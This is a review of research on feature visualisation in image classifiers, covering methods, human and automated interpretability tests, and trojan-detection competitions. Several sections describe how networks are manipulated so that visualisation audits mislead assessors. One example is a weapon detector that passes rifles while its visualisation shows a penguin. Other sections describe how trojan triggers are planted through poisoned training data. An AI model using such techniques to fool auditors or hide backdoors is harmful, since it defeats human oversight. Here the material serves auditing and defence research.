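The second manipulation needs no classifier. It relies on visualisations usually activating a unit far more strongly than photographs do, which Szokalski and Modrzejewski also found in a diffusion model. Geirhos and his co-authors added filters, which they call silent units, to one layer of ResNet-50. They gave each filter a constant negative enough to keep its output at zero for natural images. During a visualisation search, the activation rises high enough to switch these filters on, and they then dominate the result. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical visualisations,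 while the network's accuracy did not change. The manipulation worked equally well when the search started from a photograph.

Training a network to resist adversarial attacks gives only limited protection against this manipulation. In one such network, some photographs activated units more strongly than the visualisations did, so the silent units could not stay at zero for every photograph. With a small adjustment, the manipulation still worked, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%.

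### Manipulation without added parts

An assessor who inspects the network's design could find a fooling circuit or a set of extra filters. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, therefore changed only the weights, by training the network further. This training keeps the activations for real images close to their original values while reshaping the unit's response along the route from the random images where feature visualization usually starts to a chosen target picture. Real images lie away from that route, so the two aims conflict less than one might expect.

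They tried this on the "wolf spider" output of ResNet-50, with a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball as the target. The visualisation took on the dog's eyes and fur and the ball's green colour, but not the whole composition. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the output still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly.

Small networks were harder to manipulate without noticeably reducing their accuracy. Among 16 networks of different depths and widths, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the widest lost 2 to 5.

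Their most worrying example is a weapon detector that they had trained to treat assault rifles as harmless. At first, the visualisation of the rifle feature showed a rifle, so an auditor who traced the "non-weapon" decisions back to that feature would have found the fault. They then manipulated the network so that the visualisation showed a penguin. The detector still let the rifles through, and its recognition rate for other weapons fell from 99.30% to 98.04%.

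### Real images as a defence

Bareeva and colleagues suggest comparing the visualisation with dataset examples. Their manipulation preserves activations on real images, so these examples should still show what the unit responds to. In the weapon detector, the 100 strongest test images for the rifle feature included no penguins, and about 91 were the same as before the manipulation. For the wolf spider output, about 72 were the same, although the strongest image was now a Dalmatian. An assessor who saw a penguin in the visualisation but rifles in the dataset examples would have good reason to investigate. The comparison needs labelled test data, and it may work less well on data unlike those the network normally receives.

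Someone could also manipulate which dataset examples activate a network most strongly. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, so that unrelated photographs replaced those that had most strongly activated the channels of a layer. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another version, they made photographs of goldfish rank among the strongest for many channels at once. The optimised images hardly changed, and one still resembled cats even though most of the top photographs showed goldfish. The researchers warn that this doesn't make optimised images more trustworthy, because the attacks were not designed to alter those images.

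They also retrained AlexNet so that the top photographs for 200 neurons associated with people looked more balanced by gender, but the measured gender bias in the network's outputs barely changed. A company might be tempted to do the same to make a biased network look fairer.

If only a channel's top photographs or only its optimised image is misleading, comparing the two should expose the problem. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) presents ProxPulse, a method that changes both at once. On AlexNet, it gave most channels of a layer the same top photographs and nearly the same optimised image, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

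ProxPulse may not work well as a disguise. In one of the two AlexNet layers, the channels' rankings of photographs no longer resembled the original rankings (correlation −0.28), so the new pictures may partly reflect a real change in what the channels do. Bareeva and her co-authors also tried ProxPulse on the wolf spider output of ResNet-50. Accuracy fell from 76.13% to 69.03% with one setting and 58.51% with another, and the visualisation came hardly any closer to the target. Their result does not refute the original one, because they were testing a competitor to their own method and applied it to an output instead of a layer inside the network. A layer in which every channel has the same picture would also look suspicious to most assessors.

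Nanfack and colleagues found a partial defence against this kind of manipulation. When they reduced AlexNet to the about 30% of connections that mattered most for one manipulated channel, a subnetwork known as a circuit, the channel's original visualisation reappeared. They then designed another manipulation that altered the circuit too, though it worked less well when they targeted several circuits at once. Geirhos and his co-authors expect that people will keep learning to detect known manipulations and that others will keep revising them.

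An assessor can remove one of a manipulator's advantages by running the search independently and keeping the settings private. Geirhos and his co-authors assumed that the visualisation method was fixed in advance, and Bareeva and her co-authors assumed that the manipulator knew what kind of random image the search would start from. Keeping the settings private is sensible but probably not sufficient, because the manipulation using silent units still worked with a different starting image, and Bareeva and her co-authors have preliminary evidence that theirs also works against MACO.

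### How an unaltered network processes visualisations

Most developers have no reason to sabotage their own network, so Geirhos and his co-authors also devised a check for unaltered networks. If the visualisation for the "cat" output shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in the layers before that output as photographs of cats do.

They tested this in Inception-V1 by comparing the activations in each layer for three kinds of pairs:

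- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and a visualisation of the same class

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. Suppose one cat photograph ranks four units 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. The correlation is 0.8. If a visualisation ranks them 3, 1, 4, 2, its correlation with the first photograph is 0. They then rescaled the results:

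score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_same, s_diff and s_vis are the average correlations for the three kinds of pairs, in the order listed. If they were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.32, the score would be 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. A score of 1 means that the network processes visualisations as it does photographs of the same class, and 0 means that its processing of the two is no more similar than its processing of photographs from different classes.

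Comparing all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the comparison used ten random classes with ten visualisations each. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0. The activations for a visualisation of a cat differed from those for cat photographs there about as much as the activations for pictures of pizza or aeroplanes did. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

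To check whether any unusual image would get a low score, the researchers recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs, one of which contained none of the classes the network had learned. Two photographs of the same class from these collections still activated the network far more similarly than a visualisation and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change in the type of photograph therefore can't explain the low scores.

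Geirhos and his co-authors conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This seems too broad for a test of one network, its output units and a visualisation method from 2017. The measure also depends on position, because the largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each place in the image. A picture with cats' eyes scattered across it could therefore score low even if it activated the right channels. Position probably explains only part of the low scores, because cats also appear in different places in photographs. Newer methods, especially VITAL, might score higher. A high score for VITAL would mean less, though, because VITAL matches the activations of real images, which is close to what the check measures.

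Passing the check wouldn't prove much. The researchers give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on pictures of cows in fields. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass, but the developer could still wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are real images.

The developer of the X-ray classifier could run the same check by comparing pneumonia images with each other, with healthy images and with the optimised image. Chest X-rays look so alike that s_same and s_diff might be nearly equal, which would make the score very noisy. Geirhos and his co-authors left out layers where the two values differed by less than 0.01.

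### Why a maximum says little about other inputs

The theorems apply to units whose inputs and activations all lie between 0 and 1. They assume the user has better information than any real search provides, because the user knows exactly which inputs give the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are. The user may then apply any rule to predict the activation for a new input.

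A rule that always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. According to Theorem 1, for many kinds of functions, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every function f of such a kind, there is another function f′ of the same kind that has the same highest and lowest points as f, but for which the rule's prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

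A small example shows why. Let x be the brightness of a shadow in the lung, from 0 for none to 1 for completely white, and take two possible classifiers:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

Both classifiers give their lowest score, 0, for no shadow and their highest score, 1, for a completely white shadow. The optimised X-ray can therefore be the same for both. For a shadow with brightness x = 0.5, the first classifier gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the first misses all the faint pneumonias that the second finds. Any single prediction of the score at x = 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the classifiers.

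Neither classifier is contrived. Their scores never fall as the shadow gets brighter, their graphs are made of straight pieces, and a network with a single neuron and a constant can compute either one. Each graph has a flat stretch, so its highest or lowest point isn't unique, but tilting the flat parts very slightly makes it unique and barely changes the gap. The theorem covers only the error at the worst input, but in this example the two scores also differ by 0.5 on average over all values of x.

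The other theorems are about whether stronger assumptions help, and whether the user can at least tell if an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

| Assumption about the unit | Predicting the activation | Telling whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None; a neural network; a network trained to minimise its average error; straight pieces; always rising or always falling | No better than the midpoint (Theorem 1) | Impossible to guarantee (Theorem 2) |
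| Convex, meaning that the graph never bends downwards | Error can be at least a quarter of the range (Theorem 3) | Impossible to guarantee (Theorem 2) |
| Slope never exceeds a known limit L | Impossible to guarantee in general (Theorem 4) | Only if L is small (Theorem 5) |
| Linear, with two or more inputs | Impossible to guarantee in general (Theorem 6) | Impossible to guarantee in general (Theorem 7) |
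| Linear with one input, or constant | Exact (Theorem 8) | Exact (Theorem 8) |

The limit on the slope matters because f₁ and f₂ are possible only if the slope can reach 2. If the user knew the slope never exceeded 1, they could predict the score exactly, because a score that rises from 0 to 1 would have to follow the straight line f(x) = x. Developers rarely have such a tight limit for a real network.

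Even a linear function can't always be identified from its highest and lowest points. With two inputs, each between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a lowest point at (0, 1) and a highest point at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. The optimised input in the scanner example revealed the ratio of the weights because that example limited the length of the whole input instead of the range of each value. Geirhos and his co-authors acknowledge that a penalty in the search could make linear functions predictable in a similar way. This helps little with a deep network, whose units are far from linear.

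The researchers did find some evidence, which they call preliminary, that more linear units are easier for people to understand. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, those whose gradient turned less in the first steps of the search were somewhat easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and interpretability. A second measure, based on the whole path of the search, showed no such relationship.

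The theorems prove that a misleading f′ exists for every f, but not that training is likely to produce it. Geirhos and his co-authors argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but do not say how often networks learn them. In some experiments, people predicted activations better than chance. This is compatible with the theorems because a prediction can be right for one unit and wrong for another.

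The theorems also apply only to predictions made from the highest and lowest points. A developer can run the network on other images, and in the lung example a single X-ray with a shadow of 0.5 would distinguish f₁ from f₂. A few more dataset examples from the top of the ranking would help less because, as Geirhos and his co-authors point out, two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently elsewhere.

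### What manufacturers and outside assessors can rely on

Geirhos and his co-authors still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples.

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) uses synthetic inputs to explore a network. It computes inputs that strongly activate each unit in a layer, compares how the units respond to them, and flags units with unusual responses for closer inspection. In popular image classifiers, these units often turned out to respond to irrelevant or unwanted concepts. The method can work with synthetic inputs alone, so it doesn't need the training data. In exploratory use, a misleading picture mostly wastes some of the developer's time, but a fault that produces no unusual unit would go unnoticed.

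A manufacturer that examines its own unaltered network can ignore the manipulations, but the theorems and the low scores in unaltered networks still apply. If it started from a network that someone else had trained, it might have to consider the manipulations too. If letter-like strokes appear in the optimised image for pneumonia, the manufacturer should cover the hospital's lettering on real X-rays and see whether the classifier's scores change. The classifier may be using the lettering even if no strokes appear, so the same test is worthwhile whenever the training images contain such marks.

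An outside assessor who receives a visualisation from the manufacturer has to consider whether the manufacturer altered the network to make the visualisation misleading. Geirhos and his co-authors conclude that the method is not reliable for audits by anyone who did not train the network, though they don't know whether such deception will become a realistic problem. A manufacturer could also mislead an assessor without altering the network, by choosing the most reassuring picture. For one of their own figures, the researchers stopped each search where the result looked best, because there is no principled rule for when to stop.

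An assessor with access to the network could run a separate search and compare the result with dataset examples. But under item 11 of the notified bodies' questionnaire, the assessor may see only a written answer. It would then probably be most useful to ask for the follow-up test on real cases, including how the manufacturer chose them and what would have counted against its interpretation of the picture.

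## Whether people can predict a network's responses from the pictures

The theorems of Geirhos and his co-authors concern the worst case, and most real units may be easier to predict. Since 2020, researchers in Tübingen have tested this by showing people pictures of what activates a unit and asking them to predict its response to new images. Some of these researchers, including Geirhos, also worked on the theorems, so the experiments and the theorems aren't fully independent evidence.

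### The forced-choice task

In the usual version, the participant sees nine pictures on the right of the screen that strongly activate a unit, and nine on the left that activate it as little as possible. These reference pictures are either feature visualisations or dataset examples. Two new photographs appear in the middle, and the participant chooses the one they think activates the unit more. Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

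Suppose the pictures on the right all contain stripes and those on the left show smooth surfaces. If the photographs in the middle show a zebra and a clear sky, most people will choose the zebra.

Because guessing already gives 50%, the scores sound better than they are. If participants know the answer in a share k of the trials and guess in the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 · accuracy − 1

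If people either know the answer or guess between two options, an accuracy of 80% means they knew the answer 60% of the time, and an accuracy of 60% means they knew it 20% of the time. This is a simplification, since people often have a partial idea of the answer.

### Synthetic pictures against real photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first such experiments on units inside a network. The experiments used Inception-V1 and the 2017 visualisation method of Olah and his colleagues. Each unit was a channel, with its activation averaged over all positions in the image.

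Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with feature visualisations and in 92% with dataset examples, which were real photographs. Without any reference pictures, they were close to chance. The researchers had intended the dataset examples as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them. Participants were also more confident with the dataset examples, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

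The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, and covered 80 channels. Participants were right 91% of the time with dataset examples and 72% with visualisations. The drop from 82% with visualisations in the first experiment suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the participants and channels, though dataset examples did better both times. Participants who saw a single strongly activating picture, without a weakly activating one for contrast, scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a visualisation. Experts did no better than the others.

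Another worry was that published visualisations look convincing because researchers choose the best ones. In the first experiment, Olah and his co-authors or the experimenters had picked nine of the 45 channels as easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these, but the difference wasn't significant. With so few hand-picked channels, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

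One could object that real photographs had an unfair advantage, because the images participants had to judge were also real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters of feature visualisation often say that it isolates what causes a unit to respond, whereas dataset examples may also contain things that merely occur alongside the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a second task to test this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

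The experimenters took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. The participant had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who has learned that a channel responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

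Five groups of 50 crowd workers each saw different reference pictures:

| Reference pictures | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nine feature visualisations | To test the claimed advantage |
| Nine dataset examples | To provide the usual alternative |
| Five dataset examples and four visualisations | To combine the two |
| Dataset examples blurred except for one important patch | To point to the part that matters |
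| None | To measure what people can guess from the photograph alone |

Each worker answered 18 main questions about channels from nine layers. Accuracy was 67% with visualisations, between 66% and 67% with each of the other kinds of picture, and 60% without pictures. All four kinds of picture helped significantly, but no kind was significantly better than another. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers.

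People did better than chance without pictures, at 60%, because the most prominent part of a photograph is often what activates the channel. A simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered was right 63% of the time. People who saw the visualisations did about four points better than this rule, which uses no information about the network.

A large square is imprecise because it can cover the eyes and half the face at once. In some pairs the two activations were also close together, and people tended to do better when the activations were further apart. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so a more precise test might reveal an advantage of a few points that this one missed, though a large advantage would probably have shown up.

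### Larger and newer networks

Inception-V1 dates from 2014, and later networks could be easier to understand because a network with more units has less need to make one unit respond to several unrelated things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by applying the original forced-choice task to nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, another name for Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million. Most were trained on about one million images, but two were trained on 400 million.

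More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units, and about 76,000 of these answers passed all the quality checks. With dataset examples, accuracy was around 80% for each of the nine networks. Visualisations were less helpful than dataset examples for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs appeared to be harder.

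The low scores for visualisations of newer networks may be partly because researchers had tuned the method mainly on GoogLeNet. But this can't explain why the newer networks' responses were no easier to predict from dataset examples, which need no tuning. The team also included a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. Its visualisations helped people significantly more than the ordinary version's, but still far less than real photographs did.

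Most importantly, accuracy fell when the researchers made the task slightly harder. In the main experiment, the two photographs in the middle were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two networks, the researchers replaced them with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do, but accuracy with dataset examples fell sharply, and accuracy with visualisations fell almost to chance. Dataset examples were even less useful at the 95th percentile, where the researchers did not test visualisations.

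Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair, because a unit might respond to one thing at the top of its range and to another just below it. They found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, and took this as a sign that the unit behaved similarly throughout its range. This is weak evidence, since a unit that responds to both cats and cars could also produce a single peak. Either way, participants who had seen the extremes could predict little about slightly less extreme cases, as the theorems suggest.

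### A program in place of the participants

Testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, so David Klindt and his co-authors automated the task in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). They left out feature visualisations because these had done consistently worse in the experiments with people.

Klindt then worked on a larger version with two of the Tübingen researchers. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participant with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and that its developers had trained on people's judgements. The calculation has three steps:

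1. Compute the average similarity s of each middle photograph to the strongly activating reference pictures (E⁺) and to the weakly activating ones (E⁻).
2. Compare the two photographs, where q⁺ is the correct choice and q⁻ the wrong one: d = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]
3. Convert d into a probability of choosing correctly: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/α))

The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs. The team set the constant α to 0.16 so that the scores would have about the same range as people's. Their paper multiplies d by α, but they presumably divided, because they report averages of 0.99, and multiplying could never give a probability above about 0.65 with similarities between −1 and 1.

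Suppose the right photograph has a similarity of 0.5 to the strongly activating pictures and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, and the wrong photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4. Then d = (0.5 − 0.3) − (0.35 − 0.4) = 0.25, and p is about 0.83.

Across individual units, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80. The highest possible correlation was about 0.82, because noise from testing only about 30 people per unit limited the measurement of human accuracy. The researchers also predicted human accuracy on untested units before running a new experiment with 236 people. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. Participants found the high-scoring units much easier than random units and the low-scoring ones much harder, with accuracies close to the predictions.

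DreamSim has no access to the network, so it can only measure how similar images look. Its results closely match people's, which suggests that people also mostly rely on visual similarity. If so, a high score would mean that the images activating a unit look like one another and unlike the rest. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that people understand what the unit computes.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and found that its average score was above chance before it had learned anything. The score peaked at around 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect that units early in training detect simple things such as colours and that more complex detectors replace them later. So a unit can be very easy to predict but of little use for classification.

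Without human participants, the team could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with people. The average score for each network was between about 0.80 and 0.91. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. A smaller, exploratory comparison found no systematic difference in interpretability between a layer's original units and the features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. These results rest mainly on dataset examples, so they are stronger evidence about the networks than about synthetic pictures.

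### Whether newer methods have changed the result

The experiments with people between 2020 and 2023 all used visualisations based on the method from 2017. The pictures have improved since then, but these experiments don't show whether the new ones help people predict more of a network's responses.

VITAL synthesises images whose activations match those of real images. Görgün and colleagues conclude from a user study and automatic measures that these images are easier to understand than those of earlier visualisation methods. However, reassessing the old result requires a comparison with real photographs. A developer studying a unit inside the network could look at the real patches that VITAL uses as references, so the synthesised images would need to show something the patches do not.

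MACO, which fixes the strength of an image's waves and searches only over their positions, did poorly when Zhou and colleagues compared it with DiffExplainer and their own method, EnergyDPS, both of which use diffusion models. They used the 100 DINOv3 features from their automatic comparison, which come from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature and method, four people and two AI models saw four synthesised images without being told which method had produced them. These raters described what the images had in common and rated how clear that shared element was, from 1 to 4.

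| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating by people | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Average rating by GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Average rating by Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Disagreement between descriptions (lower is better) | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.251 |

A full point on a four-point scale is a large difference, even with only four raters. But the raters did not have to predict anything, so a clear description could still have been wrong. The raters were also instructed to rate more informative images higher, which favours a method that produces realistic photographs. The descriptions are harder to influence in this way, and EnergyDPS was only slightly ahead of DiffExplainer on them.

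The trial also had no group that rated dataset examples. Pictures from newer methods have outperformed older synthetic pictures, but neither this trial nor the published evidence for VITAL shows that they help people predict activations better than real photographs do. On this evidence, real photographs still rank above synthetic pictures. That ranking could change if someone repeated the forced-choice task with the newer pictures, preferably with photographs from the 99th percentile or below.

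### What a correct answer shows

The forced-choice task measures whether pictures help people tell extreme cases apart. In Borowski's experiments, the strongly activating photograph came from roughly the top 110 of 50,000 and the weakly activating one from the bottom 20. The equivalent for the X-ray classifier would be choosing between one of the highest-scoring images in the archive and one of the lowest. A radiologist could probably do this without any reference pictures, just by choosing the patient with obvious pneumonia, so a correct choice wouldn't demonstrate knowledge of the classifier. The Tübingen researchers largely avoided this problem by testing units inside the network, whose responses people could hardly guess from the photographs alone.

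The patients who matter most for safety are often those with scores near the threshold. The least extreme photographs in the Tübingen experiments were at the 85th percentile, so there is no direct evidence about ordinary activations. Accuracy fell quickly as the photographs became less extreme, so people would probably do little better than chance at ordinary activations.

Average accuracy can also hide units whose responses people can't predict. In the occlusion experiment, accuracy was close to chance for many channels. For one channel it was clearly below chance, which means that the pictures or the photographs themselves led people to the wrong answer. A manufacturer that relies on a picture of one unit can't assume that the average applies to that unit.

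The participants did not predict the network's errors either. If one channel of the X-ray classifier responded to the hospital's lettering, and every participant recognised this from the pictures, they would score 100% on that channel. They still would not know whether the pneumonia score depends on that channel, or how many patients the classifier gets wrong as a result.

### The case for synthetic pictures

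People who use feature visualisation can reasonably reply to some of this evidence that an optimised picture depends on the network and the prior, but not on which photographs a collection contains. The experiments could not show this advantage, because the photographs in the middle and the dataset examples both came from ImageNet.

In the earlier scanner example, someone could learn from an optimised picture that the unit responds to grain. Knowing this wouldn't help them in a forced-choice test with grain-free images, and might mislead them. A fairer test of this advantage would take the dataset examples from one hospital and the images in the middle from another.

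The claim that visualisations are better at isolating causes has less support. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the occlusion task to test this claim, and visualisations helped people no more than dataset examples did.

Defenders also say that visualisations work best alongside dataset examples. In the occlusion experiment, the group that saw both kinds did no better than the groups that saw one. But every group saw nine pictures in total, so each visualisation in the mixed set took the place of a photograph. Participants also could not investigate further, whereas Olah and his co-authors did so with the neuron that turned out to respond mainly to fur. The experiment suggests that simply showing the two kinds of picture together adds little, but it did not test whether the combination helps an investigator who can run new searches when the pictures conflict.

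## Tests with a known answer in faulty networks and recorded neurons

In the forced-choice experiments, people predicted activations, but a developer usually wants to use a synthesised image to find out whether the network has learned something wrong. It is hard to judge how well this works on an ordinary network, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. If the optimised image for pneumonia contains letter-like strokes, for example, the developer may have found a false cue or may be seeing letters in noise. Some researchers therefore plant a fault in the network, so that they can mark each interpretation of an image as right or wrong. Neuroscientists can do a related check by showing a synthesised image to an animal and measuring whether a neuron responds as strongly as predicted.

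### Planting the faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans in ResNet-50. A trojan makes a network give a known wrong output whenever a known trigger appears. The researchers altered a small share of the training data and trained the network for two more passes, which reduced its accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points. They used three kinds of trigger, with four trojans of each kind:

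- **Patch:** a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley emoji made the network answer "bullfrog".
- **Style:** a texture applied to the whole image. The texture of elephant skin made it answer "ice cream".
- **Natural feature:** an object that happened to be in the photograph. A fork made it answer "cicada".

Half of the patch and style trojans each worked on only one class of image. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an "orangutan". These trojans imitate failures that occur only with an unusual combination of features.

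The patches produced the planted error in 92% to 98% of test images, the styles in 82% to 100%, and the natural features in 31% to 43%. Casper and colleagues think the natural-feature trojans may be the most realistic, since any network trained on ordinary photographs will learn to associate forks with food. The hospital lettering in the X-ray example would be more like a patch, because it is a small mark that always looks the same.

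### How often people recognised the trigger

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis tools and two new ones. Each tool made 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. They then asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Nine groups of 100 people saw images from one tool per group, and a tenth group saw images from all nine.

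Four of the tools were versions of feature visualisation. They maximised either the output for the wrong class or ten inner neurons that strongly influenced that output. They built the image either from waves, as in the Fourier method, or with a CPPN, a small network that draws the image. The other tools worked as follows:

- TABOR searches for a trigger and penalises large ones.
- The adversarial patch method pastes a patch into real photographs and optimises it until the network gives the wrong answer.
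- RFLA-Perturb does the same with a patch from an image generator, by adjusting the generator's internal activations.
- RFLA-Gen retrains the generator, so that it can produce many such patches.
- SNAFUE takes synthetic patches of this kind and looks for real images that activate the network similarly.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The averages for each kind of trigger are calculated from Casper and colleagues' published results for the individual trojans.

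| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, class output | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, class output | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
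| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People did no better than guessing with the Fourier method from the forced-choice experiments. They were right three times as often with a CPPN, although both methods maximised the same class output. The way a tool constructs its images can therefore determine whether people notice a fault.

Looking inside the network didn't help either. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that some of the ten neurons had little to do with the trojan.

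The three tools with the highest averages all use patches designed to cause a wrong answer in real photographs. Even these tools were erratic. For the fork trojan, 98% of people chose the right answer with RFLA-Perturb, but only 1% did with RFLA-Gen. That is far worse than guessing, so the RFLA-Gen pictures must have led nearly everyone to a wrong option. A developer who used only RFLA-Gen could not have known this. Using all nine tools together gave the highest average, but its lead over RFLA-Perturb was not statistically significant.

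These percentages probably overstate what a developer could achieve. An accuracy of 47%, corrected for guessing, means that people knew the answer about 39% of the time. They also chose from a list that included the right answer, which a developer would not have. The options were words for natural features and pictures for patches and styles, which may explain part of the difference between the kinds of trigger.

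The researchers also tried using CLIP in place of the participants, but it was not an adequate replacement. Its average confidence in the correct option ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the tool.

### Tools that need an image of the fault

Attribution tools highlight the parts of an existing image that most influenced the output, so they can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the developer's images. Casper and colleagues therefore gave 16 of these tools an advantage and tested them on images that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how closely the highlighted area matched the patch, in ResNet-50 and in an older network called VGG-19.

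Most of the tools had difficulty beating a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. But occlusion has known weaknesses, for example with very small or very large features.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more with less information, because they don't need an image that shows the fault. The comparison is indirect, though, because attribution tools were scored on how well pixels matched, while synthesis tools were scored on people's answers. Someone who saw an image of a wallet with a green star, labelled "orangutan", might well suspect the star without any tool.

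### The 2024 competition

The researchers then invited others to do better, and Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One task was to beat the combined tools' 49% on the same 12 trojans, with ten pictures or captions per trojan. The other was to identify four more natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. The organisers' web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, lists four successful entries for the first task and five for the second.

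Yun and colleagues set a new record on the first task with RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of RFLA-Gen. Its main changes address a basic weakness of activation maximisation, which is that the strongest input for "bullfrog" mostly shows a bullfrog. Tagade and Rumbelow, who finished fourth with a method close to ordinary feature visualisation, found that maximising the class output tended to hide the trojan behind the normal features of the class. RFLA-Gen2 penalises patches that resemble the class. FEUD, the entry by Moore and colleagues, does the same, then describes its patch in words and uses a diffusion model to redraw it more clearly.

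The secret task was closer to real debugging because entrants had no list of options, though they apparently knew which wrong class each trojan produced.

| Wrong class | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
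| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Some of the wrong guesses may describe real behaviour of the network. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, so SNAFUE may have found associations that nobody planted. The benchmark counts these as errors because it has only one right answer per trojan.

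TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, identified all four triggers without synthesising any images. It converts words into directions inside the network and ranks them by how strongly they affect a class. It can also compare the altered network with a clean one and keep the words that matter only to the altered one. RFLA-Gen2 makes a similar comparison. The maker of an X-ray classifier would rarely have a clean network to compare against, since a false cue in the training data would affect every version of the product.

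Captions can introduce their own errors. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), FEUD's caption for the fork trojan correctly mentions a fork, but its caption for the apple trojan describes someone holding a blue and green object.

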